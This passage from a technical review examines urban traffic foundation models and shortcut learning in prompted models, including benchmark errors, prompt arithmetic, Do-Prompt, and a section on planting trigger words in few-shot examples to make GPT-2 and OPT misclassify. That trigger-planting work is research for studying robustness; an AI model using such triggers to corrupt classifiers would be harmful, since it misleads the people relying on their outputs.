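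UrbanDiT's largest lead is in spatial extrapolation, where half of the locations have no readings. On TaxiBJ its error is less than a quarter of CSDI's, but Yuan and colleagues had to adapt CSDI and the other baselines to this task. A baseline that fills gaps in time well may be unsuited to locations without any data, so this lead is weak evidence of the quality of UrbanDiT's prompts.

On TaxiBJ, UrbanDiT's error is surprisingly lower when whole locations are missing (8.10) than when every second time step is missing (9.38), even though in the second case it has a reading from the same cell half an hour before and after each gap. Neighbouring cells may be very informative about the missing ones. Another possibility is that training hid different cells each time, which would have let the model memorise how busy each cell in Beijing usually is. That knowledge would not help in a new city. An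 experimenter could separate the two explanations by hiding the same cells throughout training, then testing only on those cells.

In the paper's comparison of traffic speed forecasts for road networks, UrbanDiT had the lowest errors in Beijing and Shanghai, with MAEs of 1.02 and 0.78. In Nanjing, a specialised graph model called GWN did slightly better on MAE (1.50 against 1.51) and clearly better on RMSE (2.16 against 2.30).

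### Mistakes in the published tables

The RMSE can never be smaller than the MAE, since

$$\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i |e_i|\Big)^2 \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i^2.$$

For backward prediction on CrowdNJ, the appendix lists UrbanDiT with an MAE of 0.16 and an RMSE of 0.099. These numbers are almost certainly swapped. If so, UrbanDiT does slightly worse than CSDI on MAE (0.099 against 0.094) and the same on RMSE.

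This affects one of the paper's main claims, that UrbanDiT beats CSDI in backward prediction by 30.4%. With the values as printed, the average improvement in RMSE over the five datasets is 30.5%, so the published figure was probably calculated with the misplaced number. Exchanging the two values reduces the average to 22.9%, which still puts UrbanDiT well ahead.

In the forward-prediction table, the two CrowdNJ values for MC-STL, a specialised baseline, are also swapped. *UniFlow* gives the same two numbers in the right order. Both papers give the baseline iTransformer an MAE and an RMSE of 45.19 on TaxiNYC, which is possible only if every error has the same size.

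The text and the tables don't always match either. In one version of the paper, the caption of the interpolation results reads "temporal imputation". Yuan and colleagues write that UrbanDiT performs best "in most cases" of spatio-temporal imputation, but across both measures on all five datasets, it wins five of ten comparisons, ties one and loses four.

### How strong are the baselines?

A lead over specialised models means little if those models barely work, so it is useful to compare them with simple methods as well. One such method is the historical average, which *Reprogramming Vision Foundation Models for Spatio-Temporal Forecasting* (2025) defines as the mean of the readings from corresponding periods on previous days. Another is ARIMA, a classical statistical method that extrapolates each series from its own past values and errors.

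On FlowSH, ARIMA reaches an MAE of 9.15, better than all ten specialised grid and video models in the comparison and almost as good as UniST (9.10). The historical average, at 13.43, beats eight of the ten. Always forecasting zero would give an MAE of about 31.9, the average reading in FlowSH, and STResNet (45.63) and MC-STL (33.83) do worse than that. Four days of training data are probably too few for these networks. UrbanDiT's error of 5.61 is much lower than ARIMA's, so its success on FlowSH is real, but several of the models it beats there are weak baselines.

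The road data show the same weakness. In Beijing, the historical average has a lower MAE than six of the seven specialised graph models. Yuan and colleagues suggest in *UniFlow* that these models perform poorly on road networks of more than 10,000 points, which are much larger than the usual benchmarks. STID, a small network without attention or graph layers, comes close to UrbanDiT on this task, with an MAE in Beijing of 1.08 against UrbanDiT's 1.02.

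UrbanDiT's comparison also leaves out UniFlow. UniFlow has memory pools but only makes forecasts, and it outputs them directly instead of generating them from noise by diffusion. UrbanDiT does better on FlowSH, TaxiNYC and CrowdNJ, but UniFlow has a lower MAE on TaxiBJ (12.14 against 12.61), so diffusion isn't necessary for a good result there. CSDI has no memory pools and nearly matches UrbanDiT on CrowdNJ and PopBJ. The models differ in too many ways to work out from their scores how much the prompts contribute.

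### Comparisons by other researchers

Developers' published scores tend to favour their own model, since they choose the datasets and know best how to train it. *Learning to Factorize and Adapt* (2026), which proposes a competing model, includes results for UniST on traffic datasets from road sensors. The table shows the MAE on four of them when the models receive 96 readings and forecast the next 96. OpenCity is another model intended for many cities.

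| Model | PEMS-03 | PEMS-04 | PEMS-07 | PEMS-08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniST | 67.70 | 85.14 | 101.20 | 73.81 |
| STID | 45.45 | 78.13 | 71.32 | 75.87 |
| OpenCity | 34.21 | 67.24 | 50.70 | 49.47 |

UniST performs worse than STID on three of the four datasets, but better on all five grids in the UrbanDiT paper. In the shorter test, with 12 readings as input and 12 as output, UniST's error on PEMS-03 is 40.39, more than twice OpenCity's 17.90, but its error on PEMS-07 is lower than OpenCity's.

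These results don't necessarily show that UniST's prompts work poorly. UniST was built for grids, so the sensor data may not suit its design. *Learning to Factorize and Adapt* used the official code or released versions of UniST and OpenCity. If UniST received no further training on the sensor data, the comparison with STID partly tested how well UniST handles unfamiliar data. It is safer to conclude that a model's rank depends heavily on the type of data, the forecasting horizon and who sets up the test.

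None of these results concern UrbanDiT. The forecasting comparison in *UrbanFM* (2026), a benchmark project with up to 12 datasets, omits both UrbanDiT and UniST but includes FactoST, another prompted model. Zhong, Qiu and colleagues train FactoST on patterns over time before adapting it to spatial data (*Learning to Factorize Spatio-Temporal Foundation Models*).

### What an average score hides

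A model's average error can improve even when its forecasts get worse at most locations. Suppose a city has 10 busy cells and 90 quiet ones, and a model's average error is 100 vehicles in the busy cells and 2 in the quiet ones. Its overall mean absolute error (MAE) is 11.8. A second model lowers the error in the busy cells to 80 but doubles it to 4 in the quiet ones. Its MAE is 11.6, so it scores better on the benchmark although its forecasts are worse in 90 of the 100 cells.

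*UniST-Pred* (2026), which describes a different model despite the similar name, also points out that average accuracy doesn't show whether a gain holds across locations or comes from a subset of easy cases. It therefore examines locations separately and finds that its model does particularly well where traffic is heavy. Such a breakdown would be especially useful for FlowSH, where UrbanDiT has its biggest lead in forward prediction. The standard deviation of the FlowSH readings is more than four times their mean, so a few busy cells could dominate the score.

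A model that scores well on clean data can also be sensitive to small disturbances. In *UniFlow*, Yuan and colleagues added random noise to the data. With noise equal to 10% of the average reading, UniFlow's MAE on TaxiBJ rose from 12.14 to 14.52, while UniST's rose only from 14.04 to 14.61, so UniFlow's lead shrank from 1.90 to 0.09.

A model that withstands noise may still rely on a shortcut. Zero-mean random noise leaves the overall size of the numbers, the grid and the recording interval almost unchanged, so a model can still use any of these to identify the city. The ordinary test sets, such as the held-back weeks from cities A and B, can't rule out a shortcut either.

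### Removing UrbanDiT's prompts

Yuan and colleagues tested the prompts' contribution more directly with an ablation on TaxiBJ. They removed the time, frequency, spatial and task prompts one at a time, then all four together, and measured the RMSE. Every removal increased the error. Removing all four prompts increased it most, followed by removing the frequency prompt alone.

They don't state whether they trained a new model for each version or deleted the prompts from the finished one. If they trained new models, the higher error means that UrbanDiT learns TaxiBJ better with the prompts than without them. If they only deleted the prompts, it means that the finished model depends on them, but some of the increase in error may just be due to the unfamiliar input.

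UrbanDiT's error increases when its prompts are removed, which is good evidence that it uses them on familiar data. This doesn't show what the prompts encode, since a prompt that only identified the dataset could also help. Fitting several datasets with one model can be hard. Joint training raised the MAE of PatchTST, which has no memory pools, on seven of eight datasets, for instance from 17.03 to 21.27 on TaxiNYC. If UrbanDiT's prompts only prevented this kind of confusion between datasets, removing them would still increase the error.

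However, joint training doesn't always require memory pools. *UniSTD* (2025) reports that a single model with a mixture of expert modules outperformed specialised models on TaxiBJ and on other kinds of data. Its figures need checking, because it describes a rise from 16.3 to 39.6 on a measure of image quality as a 25% improvement.

A more informative ablation of UrbanDiT would replace the pools with one learned vector per dataset and retrain the model. If this version did equally well on familiar data, the pools would contribute no more there than the dataset's identity. If it did worse, the pools would have to contain something more specific, such as the current traffic pattern.

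The importance of the frequency prompt may seem to show that UrbanDiT recognises the daily rhythm. But TaxiBJ has a reading every half hour, so the 24 time steps of input and forecast cover only 12 hours, and the slowest wave that the Fourier transform can separate has a period of 12 hours. The transform of readings $x_0, \dots, x_{T-1}$ is

$$\hat x_f = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} x_t\, e^{-2\pi i f t/T},$$

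and at $f = 0$ this is simply the sum of the readings. If UrbanDiT applies the transform to raw traffic counts, the frequency prompt therefore receives the overall level of traffic along with the shape of the curve. No other component can be larger than this sum when the readings are all positive or zero, so filters that keep the strongest waves would keep it too. The level may be a legitimate help in forecasting taxis in Beijing, but it is also the cue behind the shortcut in the example of cities A and B. Removing only the $f = 0$ component and retraining the model would show how much of the benefit depends on it.

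In UniFlow's ablation, removing any of its four memories also raised the error. *UniFlow* also compares the retrieval weights of individual districts. Central Beijing and central Shanghai had similar weights, and so did two outlying residential areas, one in each city. This counts against the idea that the memories hold only city labels, because such labels would separate Beijing from Shanghai. But these are only two selected pairs, and the weights, like UniST's, don't show what the forecasts depend on.

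## Controlled experiments: planting a shortcut and then reversing it

UrbanDiT's ablation showed that its prompts help on familiar data, but not why. To test one possible explanation, an experimenter can choose a cue, set how strongly it correlates with the correct output in the training data, and then change that correlation in the test data. If the scores fall as the correlation changes, the model relied on the cue.

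### Setting the strength of the link

Let $Y$ be the label the model should predict and $Z$ the confounder, both either 0 or 1. Sheng and colleagues, who train prompts for GPT-2, measure the link between them with a ratio that Ding and colleagues introduced in 2024:

$$\alpha = \frac{P(Y=1 \mid Z=1)}{P(Y=1 \mid Z=0)}.$$

At $\alpha = 1$, knowing $Z$ doesn't help predict $Y$. If half of all examples have $Y=1$ and half have $Z=1$, the two probabilities add up to one, so at $\alpha = 5$ they are 5/6 and 1/6.

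In the traffic example, let $Z=1$ stand for large numbers and $Y=1$ for a quiet Saturday. A training set of 1,200 weeks with $\alpha = 5$ then looks like this:

| | Quiet Saturday | Busy Saturday |
|---|---|---|
| Large numbers | 500 | 100 |
| Small numbers | 100 | 500 |

A rule that uses only $Z$ forecasts a quiet Saturday for large numbers and a busy one for small numbers. It is right in 500 + 500 of the 1,200 weeks, or 83%. For the test, the experimenter reverses the ratio to 1/5, which swaps the 500s and the 100s. The same rule is now right in 100 + 100 weeks, or 17%. A rule that uses the weekly rhythm is equally accurate on both sets.

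Here 200 training weeks break the link, so the two rules no longer have equal training losses, as they did in the theory section. But using $Z$ can still pay. If rhythm and size are independent once $Y$ is known, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(Y=1 \mid x, z)}{P(Y=0 \mid x, z)} = \frac{P(x \mid Y=1)}{P(x \mid Y=0)} \cdot \frac{P(Y=1 \mid z)}{P(Y=0 \mid z)},$$

where $x$ is the rhythm. Suppose two noisy weeks favour a quiet Saturday by two to one, and the numbers are small. In training, the last factor is 1/5, so the odds are 0.4 and the better forecast is a busy Saturday. After the reversal that factor is 5 and the odds are ten to one for a quiet Saturday. If the rhythm had favoured a quiet Saturday by a hundred to one, the forecast would have been right both times. A planted cue should therefore do the most harm where the real evidence is weak.

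### Subtracting a confounder prompt

Sheng and colleagues wanted to remove such a cue from a learned prompt after training. They used five text datasets, each with a yes-or-no label and a yes-or-no confounder.

| Dataset | Label | Confounder |
|---|---|---|
| SHAC | a clinical note records drug abuse | which of two sources the note comes from |
| MIMIC | discharge or death, predicted from notes of the first 48 hours in hospital | the patient's sex |
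| Hate Speech | the text is hate speech | synthetic text or posts from a white supremacist forum |
| Civil Comments | an online comment is toxic | whether it mentions Black identity |
| Amazon Reviews | the review is positive | clothing or another product |

They chose which examples to include, without editing any text, so that labels and confounders were balanced and $\alpha$ was either 0.2 or 5 in training. The backbone was a frozen GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, used with a prompt of 100 vectors. GPT-2 is a generative model, but here it was used only for classification, by comparing its scores for two words that stood for the two labels.

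The method begins with an initial prompt $P_0$. Training on the labels $Y$ turns it into a task prompt $P_t$, and the difference $\tau_t = P_t - P_0$ is called the task vector. A second prompt, trained on the same texts to predict $Z$, gives a confounder vector $\tau_c = P_c - P_0$. Plain prompt arithmetic (PA) combines the two:

$$P_{\text{PA}} = P_0 + \tau_t + \lambda\,\tau_c.$$

A negative $\lambda$ subtracts what the second prompt learned. (The paper also plots values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.8, which would add the confounder if one follows the printed formula, so its sign convention isn't clear.)

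Subtraction is only guaranteed to have the opposite effect of addition if the output depends linearly on the prompt. Take the function $f(P) = P^2$ at $P = 1$. Adding 1 to $P$ raises the output by 3, but subtracting 1 lowers it by only 1. One can replace the model with a straight-line approximation around some prompt $P$:

$$f^{\text{lin}}(x; P + \tau) = f(x; P) + \nabla_P f(x; P)^\top \tau.$$

In the example, the slope is 2, so the approximation rises by 2 in one direction and falls by 2 in the other. Sheng and colleagues tested two variants that use this idea:

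- LinPA trains both vectors in the approximation around $P_0$, giving $P_0 + \tau_t^{\text{lin}} + \lambda\,\tau_c^{\text{lin}}$.
- HyPA, the method they propose, trains the task prompt in the ordinary way. It then trains only the confounder vector in the approximation, which it takes around the finished task prompt $P_t$, giving $P_0 + \tau_t + \lambda\,\tau_c^{\text{lin}}$.

HyPA feeds the combined prompt back into the real, nonlinear model, so adding and subtracting have only roughly opposite effects, and these become less closely opposite as the step grows.

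Subtraction may also remove too much. Because $Y$ predicts $Z$ in 83% of the training texts, a prompt that learns to predict whether a comment mentions Black identity can use the comment's toxicity as a clue. Subtracting this prompt would then also weaken toxicity detection. Sheng and colleagues use the same texts for both tasks, although they acknowledge that earlier work on such arithmetic advised against tasks that share inputs.

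They chose the $\lambda$ that gave the best score on the confounder group where the model did worst, using validation data with the same $\alpha$ as the training data.

### Where the subtraction worked

The main score is the area under the precision-recall curve. The model ranks all texts by its predicted probability that $Y=1$. At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of texts up to that point that have $Y=1$, and recall is the share of all $Y=1$ texts found by then. The area averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.5 because half of the texts have $Y=1$. A ranking that uses only $Z$, with texts with the same $Z$ in random order, would score 0.80 at the training ratio and 0.34 after the reversal.

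The table lists the average over five random seeds after the reversal, so models trained at 0.2 were tested at 5 and vice versa.

| Score on reversed data | PA, trained at 0.2 | LinPA, 0.2 | HyPA, 0.2 | PA, trained at 5 | LinPA, 5 | HyPA, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAC | 0.864 | 0.610 | 0.919 | 0.581 | 0.667 | 0.654 |
| MIMIC | 0.413 | 0.511 | 0.443 | 0.451 | 0.518 | 0.509 |
| Hate Speech | 0.453 | 0.454 | 0.656 | 0.497 | 0.560 | 0.532 |
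| Civil Comments | 0.534 | 0.536 | 0.788 | 0.706 | 0.566 | 0.751 |
| Amazon Reviews | 0.951 | 0.854 | 0.967 | 0.957 | 0.869 | 0.978 |

HyPA scores highest in six of the ten cases and beats PA in all ten. Its clearest success is on Civil Comments after training at 0.2, where it scores 0.788, while PA (0.534) and LinPA (0.536) are barely better than random.

Those two nearly identical scores have different causes. Sheng and colleagues also tested each model at a series of ratios and fitted a straight line to its scores against $\log \alpha$. For PA, the line has a slope of 0.271 and the average score over all ratios is 0.748, so it had learned the task but depended heavily on the cue. For LinPA, the slope is only 0.029 but the average is 0.552, so it had learned very little about either the task or the cue. A flat line therefore doesn't prove that a model is robust, because random guessing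 also produces a perfectly flat line.

This also explains LinPA's wins on MIMIC. Its scores there, 0.511 and 0.518, are the highest of the three methods, but they are what random guessing would give. No method learned this task properly, since the best average over all ratios was 0.567. The model read at most 256 tokens of each text, which may have cut off much of a patient's notes.

On SHAC trained at 5, LinPA scores 0.667 and HyPA 0.654, but this gap is much smaller than the variation between seeds (HyPA's standard deviation is 0.200). Choosing $\lambda$ using the test data, which nobody could do in practice, puts HyPA ahead, at 0.66 against 0.53. On Hate Speech trained at 5, HyPA is again slightly behind LinPA, and HyPA's standard deviation is again large, at 0.178.

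Two further measures combine performance and robustness. One is the average score over all test ratios. The other, the Adjusted Integral, adds the average distance from the score $s_{\text{ID}}$ at the training ratio to the shortfall of that score from 1:

$$\text{AI} = \operatorname{mean}_\alpha |s_{\text{ID}} - s_\alpha| + (1 - s_{\text{ID}}).$$

Sheng and colleagues report that HyPA does best on both measures in nearly every setting. These two results are not independent, because if a model does best at its training ratio, the absolute value drops out and AI equals $1 - \operatorname{mean}_\alpha s_\alpha$, which is one minus the first measure. For example, HyPA's results on Civil Comments after training at 0.2 are 0.847 and 0.153, which add up to 1. Sheng and colleagues also state that HyPA consistently outperforms PA, but on MIMIC trained at 5, PA is narrowly ahead on both the first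 measure (0.550 against 0.546) and AI (0.452 against 0.455, where lower is better).

The damage also varies widely between datasets at the same $\alpha$, which is more interesting for an audit. On Amazon Reviews, even PA scores above 0.95 after the reversal, perhaps because a review's sentiment is usually so obvious that the product category adds nothing. The direction of the link matters too. On SHAC, PA scores 0.864 when trained at $\alpha = 0.2$ but 0.581 when trained at $\alpha = 5$, although the two links are equally strong. So $\alpha$ measures the strength of the link in the data, not how much a model relies on it. The main results also omit the ordinary task prompt with nothing subtracted, so they don't show how strong each shortcut was before the arithmetic.

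#### Other methods and other backbones

Sheng and colleagues compared HyPA with five established methods for countering shortcuts. For example, GroupDRO trains the model to do well on whichever group currently has the highest loss, and DANN trains it to produce internal vectors from which a second network can't identify the group. HyPA had higher average scores on nearly all the datasets. It also performed about as well as applying the same arithmetic to all of GPT-2's parameters, while training about 1,600 times fewer parameters.

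HyPA did not outperform PA with every backbone. With versions of the newer language model Qwen3, HyPA raised the average score on SHAC and Hate Speech from 0.818 to 0.843 at 0.6 billion parameters and from 0.807 to 0.845 at 1.7 billion. The 8-billion-parameter model scored highest, but HyPA's more complicated training did not improve its score (0.913 with PA and 0.912 with HyPA).

Prompt length had no consistent effect either. Sheng and colleagues tried prompts of 50, 100 and 150 vectors, and the longer ones helped slightly on some datasets but not on others. This is only weak evidence against the idea that a small prompt protects against shortcuts, because even 50 vectors is far more than the single vector proposed in the theory section for testing it.

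#### Blocking the cue or erasing it

A prompt could reduce the influence of the confounder in two ways. It could erase the information about $Z$ from the model's internal vectors, or leave it there and stop it from affecting the answer. To tell these apart, Sheng and colleagues measured how far the confounder moves the internal vectors in the direction that decides the label:

$$\text{Sen} = |W_{\text{task}} \cdot v_{\text{conf}}|, \qquad v_{\text{conf}} = \mathbb{E}[h \mid Z=1] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid Z=0].$$

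Here $h$ is the internal vector and $W_{\text{task}}$ is the difference between the output vectors of the two label words. Suppose $W_{\text{task}} = (0, 1)$. If the two groups differ on average by (3, 0), we can use $h$ to tell them apart, but the sensitivity is 0, so the difference has no direct effect on the label. If they differ by (3, 2) instead, the sensitivity is 2.

They also trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict $Z$ from $h$. On SHAC and Hate Speech, the probe remained accurate while the sensitivity fell, so $h$ still contained the information but it had less influence. On MIMIC, both accuracy and sensitivity fell, which suggests that the prompt had erased some of the information. The results for Civil Comments and Amazon Reviews were in between.

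On SHAC, Hate Speech and MIMIC, these drops occurred at extreme values of $\lambda$, so they may not apply to the prompts behind the main results. A linear probe can also miss information that a nonlinear one would find. Sheng and colleagues conclude that the analysis doesn't identify a unique mechanism.

In another ablation, they trained the confounder vector around the initial prompt instead of the task prompt. This made the combined prompt worse in most settings but better on MIMIC. They tentatively suggest that the cue and the real features are closely entangled in MIMIC, so a confounder vector trained around the task prompt also picks up parts of the task.

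#### The labels it needs

HyPA needs $Z$ for every training text to compute the confounder vector and for the validation data to choose $\lambda$, but not when the finished model is in use. In the traffic example, the developer would first have to suspect the counting unit and record it for every week. HyPA can therefore weaken only shortcuts that are already known. The measure $\alpha$ also applies only to a two-valued label and a two-valued confounder. A week of generated readings has neither until somebody reduces it to a yes-or-no question, such as whether Saturday is busy.

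### Do-Prompt: limiting what a prompt can carry

In *Do-Prompt* (ICML 2026), Chen, Huang and colleagues try to prevent the shortcut during training. They work with vision-language models that classify images and don't generate anything, using multi-modal prompts, which steer the processing of both images and text. They argue that prompts can become a "high-capacity shortcut pathway" for cues from the training environment, such as backgrounds, textures or the style of a dataset, which fail elsewhere.

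Their remedy has two parts. The first makes the prompt noisy and charges a price for precision. Instead of fixed numbers, the network computes a mean and a spread for each prompt $u_i$ from internal features $h$ and draws the prompt at random:

$$q_\phi(u_i \mid h) = \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_i(h),\, \operatorname{diag} \sigma_i^2(h)\big).$$

Training adds a penalty for each prompt, $\text{KL}\big(q_\phi(u_i \mid h)\,\|\,p(u_i)\big)$, which measures how far this distribution departs from a fixed reference distribution $p$ that does not depend on the input. If the reference is the standard normal distribution, the usual choice, each number in the prompt costs

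$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\big).$$

A number with mean 0 and spread 1 is pure noise, so it carries no information, and its penalty is 0. A number with mean 2 and spread 0.1 has a penalty of 3.8, or about 5.5 bits. Averaged over all inputs, the penalty is at least as large as the information the prompt carries about $h$, so keeping the penalty low limits that information. This technique is called a variational information bottleneck.

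*VaMP* (Cheng and Han, 2025) had already used random prompts of this kind, computing a separate one for each image. Unlike *VaMP*, Do-Prompt uses the bottleneck against shortcuts and intervenes on the prompt.

For these interventions, Chen and colleagues divide each prompt into a core part and an environment part, $u_i = [u_i^{\text{core}}; u_i^{\text{env}}]$. During training they disturb only the environment part in one of three ways: they mask it, swap it or resample it. Masking blanks it out, swapping presumably exchanges it with that of another image, and resampling draws it again. A second loss penalises any resulting change in the predicted label probabilities:

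$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{do}} = \mathbb{E}_k\, \text{KL}\big(p_\theta(y \mid I; u_i)\,\|\,p_\theta(y \mid I; \tilde u_i^{\,k})\big),$$

where $I$ is the image and $\tilde u_i^{\,k}$ is the prompt after disturbance $k$. The name of the method comes from the "do" notation in causal inference, which marks a variable that an experimenter sets by force rather than merely observes.

Neither loss contains a label for the confounder, which would be a great advantage over HyPA but also makes it harder to see how training identifies the cue. The bottleneck penalizes every bit equally, and the theory section showed that choosing between two features takes only one bit. If "grass in the background" needs fewer bits than "shape of a cow", a tight bottleneck could even favour the grass.

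The second loss has a similar gap. A model can reduce $\mathcal{L}_{\text{do}}$ to zero by ignoring the environment part and storing the background cue in the core part, which the interventions don't change. The two losses don't prevent this by themselves. An auditor could check for this by planting a cue with a known $\alpha$ and training a probe to predict the cue from the core part alone.

There is some theoretical support for limiting a prompt's information. *Decoupled Mode Connectivity for Base-to-Novel Generalization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that penalties added to prompt training should not change when the classes are permuted. In an idealised model, breaking this rule reduces accuracy on new classes, and the smallest possible reduction is proportional to the information the prompt holds about the labels of the training classes. This result covers only that kind of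 information, while Do-Prompt's bottleneck limits all kinds.

Chen and colleagues tested Do-Prompt on classes left out of training, on other datasets, and on altered versions of the image collection ImageNet. For the first test, developers usually divide a dataset's classes in two, train the prompt with 16 images from each class in one half, and test it on both halves, as *ProCAP* (2026) describes for another method. Chen and colleagues report consistent gains in all three tests, especially on datasets with a strong bias in style or texture.

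One would expect that pattern if Do-Prompt reduces reliance on such cues. But none of these tests fixes the strength of a particular cue in training and then reverses it, as Sheng and colleagues did. New classes and datasets differ from the old ones in many ways, and a noisy, restricted prompt might help simply because it overfits less.

Their ablations remove the main components one at a time, compare the three kinds of intervention and measure the extra computation, which is reported as negligible. Another analysis checks whether predictions stay the same when the prompt is disturbed. Since training rewards this, a good result shows that the training worked, but not that the model ignores backgrounds. The interventions change the prompt and not the picture, so the backbone still processes the grass. Testing whether the prediction depends on the grass would require replacing it in the picture.

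### Planting a shortcut in the examples

Written prompts that contain example pairs need no training, so an experimenter can plant a cue in them directly. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, did this with GPT-2 and with OPT, a family of language models from Meta. They gave the model four labelled short texts, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, and added a trigger to every example with one chosen label, say "positive". The trigger was either a single word, which the paper gives as "Water" in one place and "movie" in another, or the sentence "This is a shortcut". They then added the same trigger to test reviews with the opposite label. A model that had linked the trigger with "positive" would get these reviews wrong.

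On one set of film reviews, the single trigger word cut the larger GPT-2's accuracy from 63.46% to 22.01%. Random guessing would score 50%, so the model was following the trigger and not merely confused by it. The 13-billion-parameter OPT scored 96.03% on another set of reviews without a trigger, but its accuracy still fell by 20.63 points with the trigger word and 33.72 points with the trigger sentence.

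Two controls support this reading. Accuracy usually changed by less than 5 points when only the examples contained triggers, and it changed by less than 4 when only the test reviews did. The large drops appeared only when both contained the trigger.

Tang and colleagues also concluded that larger models rely more on shortcuts, but their results for OPT, averaged over the four classification datasets, only partly support this.

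| Parameters of OPT | Average drop with the word (points) | Average drop with the sentence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 8.8 | 29.6 |
| 2.7 billion | 5.4 | 30.9 |
| 6.7 billion | 9.4 | 29.5 |
| 13 billion | 18.9 | 32.9 |

With the word trigger, only the largest model stands out, and with the sentence trigger there is hardly any trend. The comparison between the two GPT-2 models is not very informative, because the smaller one scored about 50% even without a trigger and so, like LinPA on MIMIC, its performance had little room to fall.

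One result suggests that a stronger link between trigger and label does not always do more harm. In a test with eight examples, Tang and colleagues put the trigger in either one or all four of the examples with the chosen label, and the single trigger caused the larger drop even though its link to the label was weaker. When one example has the trigger, three of the seven without it also have the label, so $\alpha$ is only 7/3. When all four have it, no example without the trigger has the label, so $\alpha$ is infinite.

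Triggers also worked better at the end of a text than at a random position. Even a Shakespearean or biblical writing style could serve as a trigger. Style is the most realistic of these cues, since reviews from different websites may well differ in style.

GPT-2 and OPT are old models, and these results may not hold for the much more capable language models of 2026. But the experiment does separate the effect of the backbone's earlier training from the effect of training on the planted examples. Nobody trained anything on those examples, so the tendency to pick up the trigger must have come from the earlier training. Gradient descent could exploit the same tendency when learning a prompt, and nobody could spot the trigger by reading that prompt.

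#### When the model ignores the examples

A model can also learn a shortcut while learning to use examples. Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, trained an 80-million-parameter transformer from scratch to classify images from labelled examples in its input. They used Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land and water birds in which the background, land or sea, usually matches the bird. A frozen image model, DINOv2, first turned each picture into a vector of 768 numbers. Within each class, 10% of the examples had the wrong background, which corresponds to $\alpha = 9$ if the classes are balanced. In the test pictures, all four combinations of bird and background were equally common, so this experiment removed the link instead of reversing it. The main score was accuracy on the worst combination. A rule that uses only the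 background gets 50% overall but 0% on that score.

With standard training, the model did as well on this score with two examples as with 512. It had memorised the difference between land and water birds in its weights and did not use the examples. An earlier section raised the same worry about Prompt Diffusion, and this experiment shows that such memorisation does happen. Harutyunyan and colleagues prevented it by shuffling the 768 positions of the vectors differently for each training sequence, so that the model could learn the classes only from the examples.

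Even then, the model was about 5 points less accurate on the worst combination than on the common ones. To reduce its reliance on the background cue, they built training sequences in which the cue held among the examples but not among the pictures to be classified. On the original Waterbirds, this helped little more than the shuffling had. DINOv2 represents birds much more clearly than backgrounds. A linear classifier trained on 512 pictures recognised the type of bird from its vectors with 95% accuracy, but the background with only 65%.

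So they made the cue stronger by adding a fixed vector to the representations of all pictures with one background and subtracting it from those of all pictures with the other. The vector was as long as an average picture's representation, and a linear classifier could then recognise the background perfectly. On this version, the new training method did far better than the standard one.

The only change was how clearly the transformer's input represented the cue; the pictures and the value of $\alpha$ stayed the same. This agrees with the simplified linear model in the theory section, in which the backbone's representation determines which of two rules the model learns when both fit the data. It is indirect evidence for learned prompts, since this transformer had no learned prompt and was not frozen.

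The resistance to shortcuts did not carry over easily to new tasks. A model trained on Waterbirds alone could learn other tasks from examples, but it failed when those tasks had misleading cues of their own. Training on many artificial tasks with different cues helped, most reliably when the new task resembled the artificial ones.

### From planted cues to natural ones

In all these experiments, someone chose the cue. The researchers planted it in different ways, and each method misses some feature of naturally occurring cues.

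Tang and colleagues added text as a cue, and Harutyunyan and colleagues added a vector. Such cues are clean and easy to switch on and off, but the model may also learn them more easily than a natural cue. An edit can also change more than the researcher intended. *Compared to What?* (2026) makes this point about prompts in which a researcher changes, for instance, "male" to "female" in a patient's record. The edit also alters word statistics and other features of the text, so there is no unique answer to how the patient's gender affects the output. Tang and colleagues' controls address part of this problem because they measure the effect of the trigger on its own.

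Sheng and colleagues selected real texts instead of editing them, so their cues are as messy as natural ones. In SHAC, a clinical note's layout, its abbreviations and the kind of patients it describes can all reveal its source. The experiment shows whether the model depends on these cues as a group, but not which of them it depends on.

Selection also makes the data unlike the data the model would be used on. Only 8% of the original Civil Comments are toxic and 3.4% mention Black identity, whereas both shares are 50% in the experiment. The scores therefore can't be used to estimate performance on a real comment site. With 8% toxic comments, a random ranking would score about 0.08 instead of 0.5. An exact reversal of the link is also probably rare in practice. If one hospital treats more patients with drug problems than another, the gap may shrink over the years without reversing, and the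 source of a note is informative while the gap lasts.

A model that passes a test for one planted cue may still use others. Researchers have found unplanted biases in prompts trained on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. Reversing the link between large numbers and office weeks tests whether the traffic model depends on the size of the numbers, but not whether it also recognises a city by the dimensions of its grid or the time between readings.

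## Tests on unseen classes, domains and cities

Planting a cue tests for a single shortcut that the experimenter already suspects. To find others, researchers test models on unaltered data, such as texts from new domains, pictures of new classes or traffic from a new city. Because these data differ from the training data in many ways at once, the tests can reveal failures that nobody anticipated, but the cause of a failure is harder to identify.

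### New domains for a language model

In 2021, Lester and colleagues compared prompt tuning with full retraining of T5 on question answering in domains absent from the training data, and found prompt tuning more robust. They attribute this to the prompt capturing the definition of the task while the model's general language parameters stay fixed. Full retraining changes those parameters too, so it can fit them to peculiarities of the training domain.

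This finding favours learned prompts, but as the theory section explained, the robustness could come from the prompt's small size or from the frozen backbone. That section proposed a test that shortens the prompt from 100 vectors to one. The 11-billion-parameter T5 would suit this test because it performed well even with a single vector.

Some shortcuts still work in a new domain. If the answer usually appears near words from the question in every domain, a prompt that relies on this pattern will pass the test.

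### New classes for an image classifier

The evidence against learned prompts comes mainly from CLIP, a model that matches images with text and generates neither. CLIP converts a picture $x$ into a vector $z$, and each candidate description, such as "a photo of a spider", into a vector $t_k$. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Feature Eraser*, give the probability of class $k$ as

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\cos(t_k, z)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(t_j, z)/\tau)},$$

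where $\cos$ measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction and $\tau$ is a small constant. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.01 and a picture has a similarity of 0.25 to "spider" and 0.27 to "crab". CLIP then gives the crab a probability of 88%, so small changes in the text vectors can reverse the answer.

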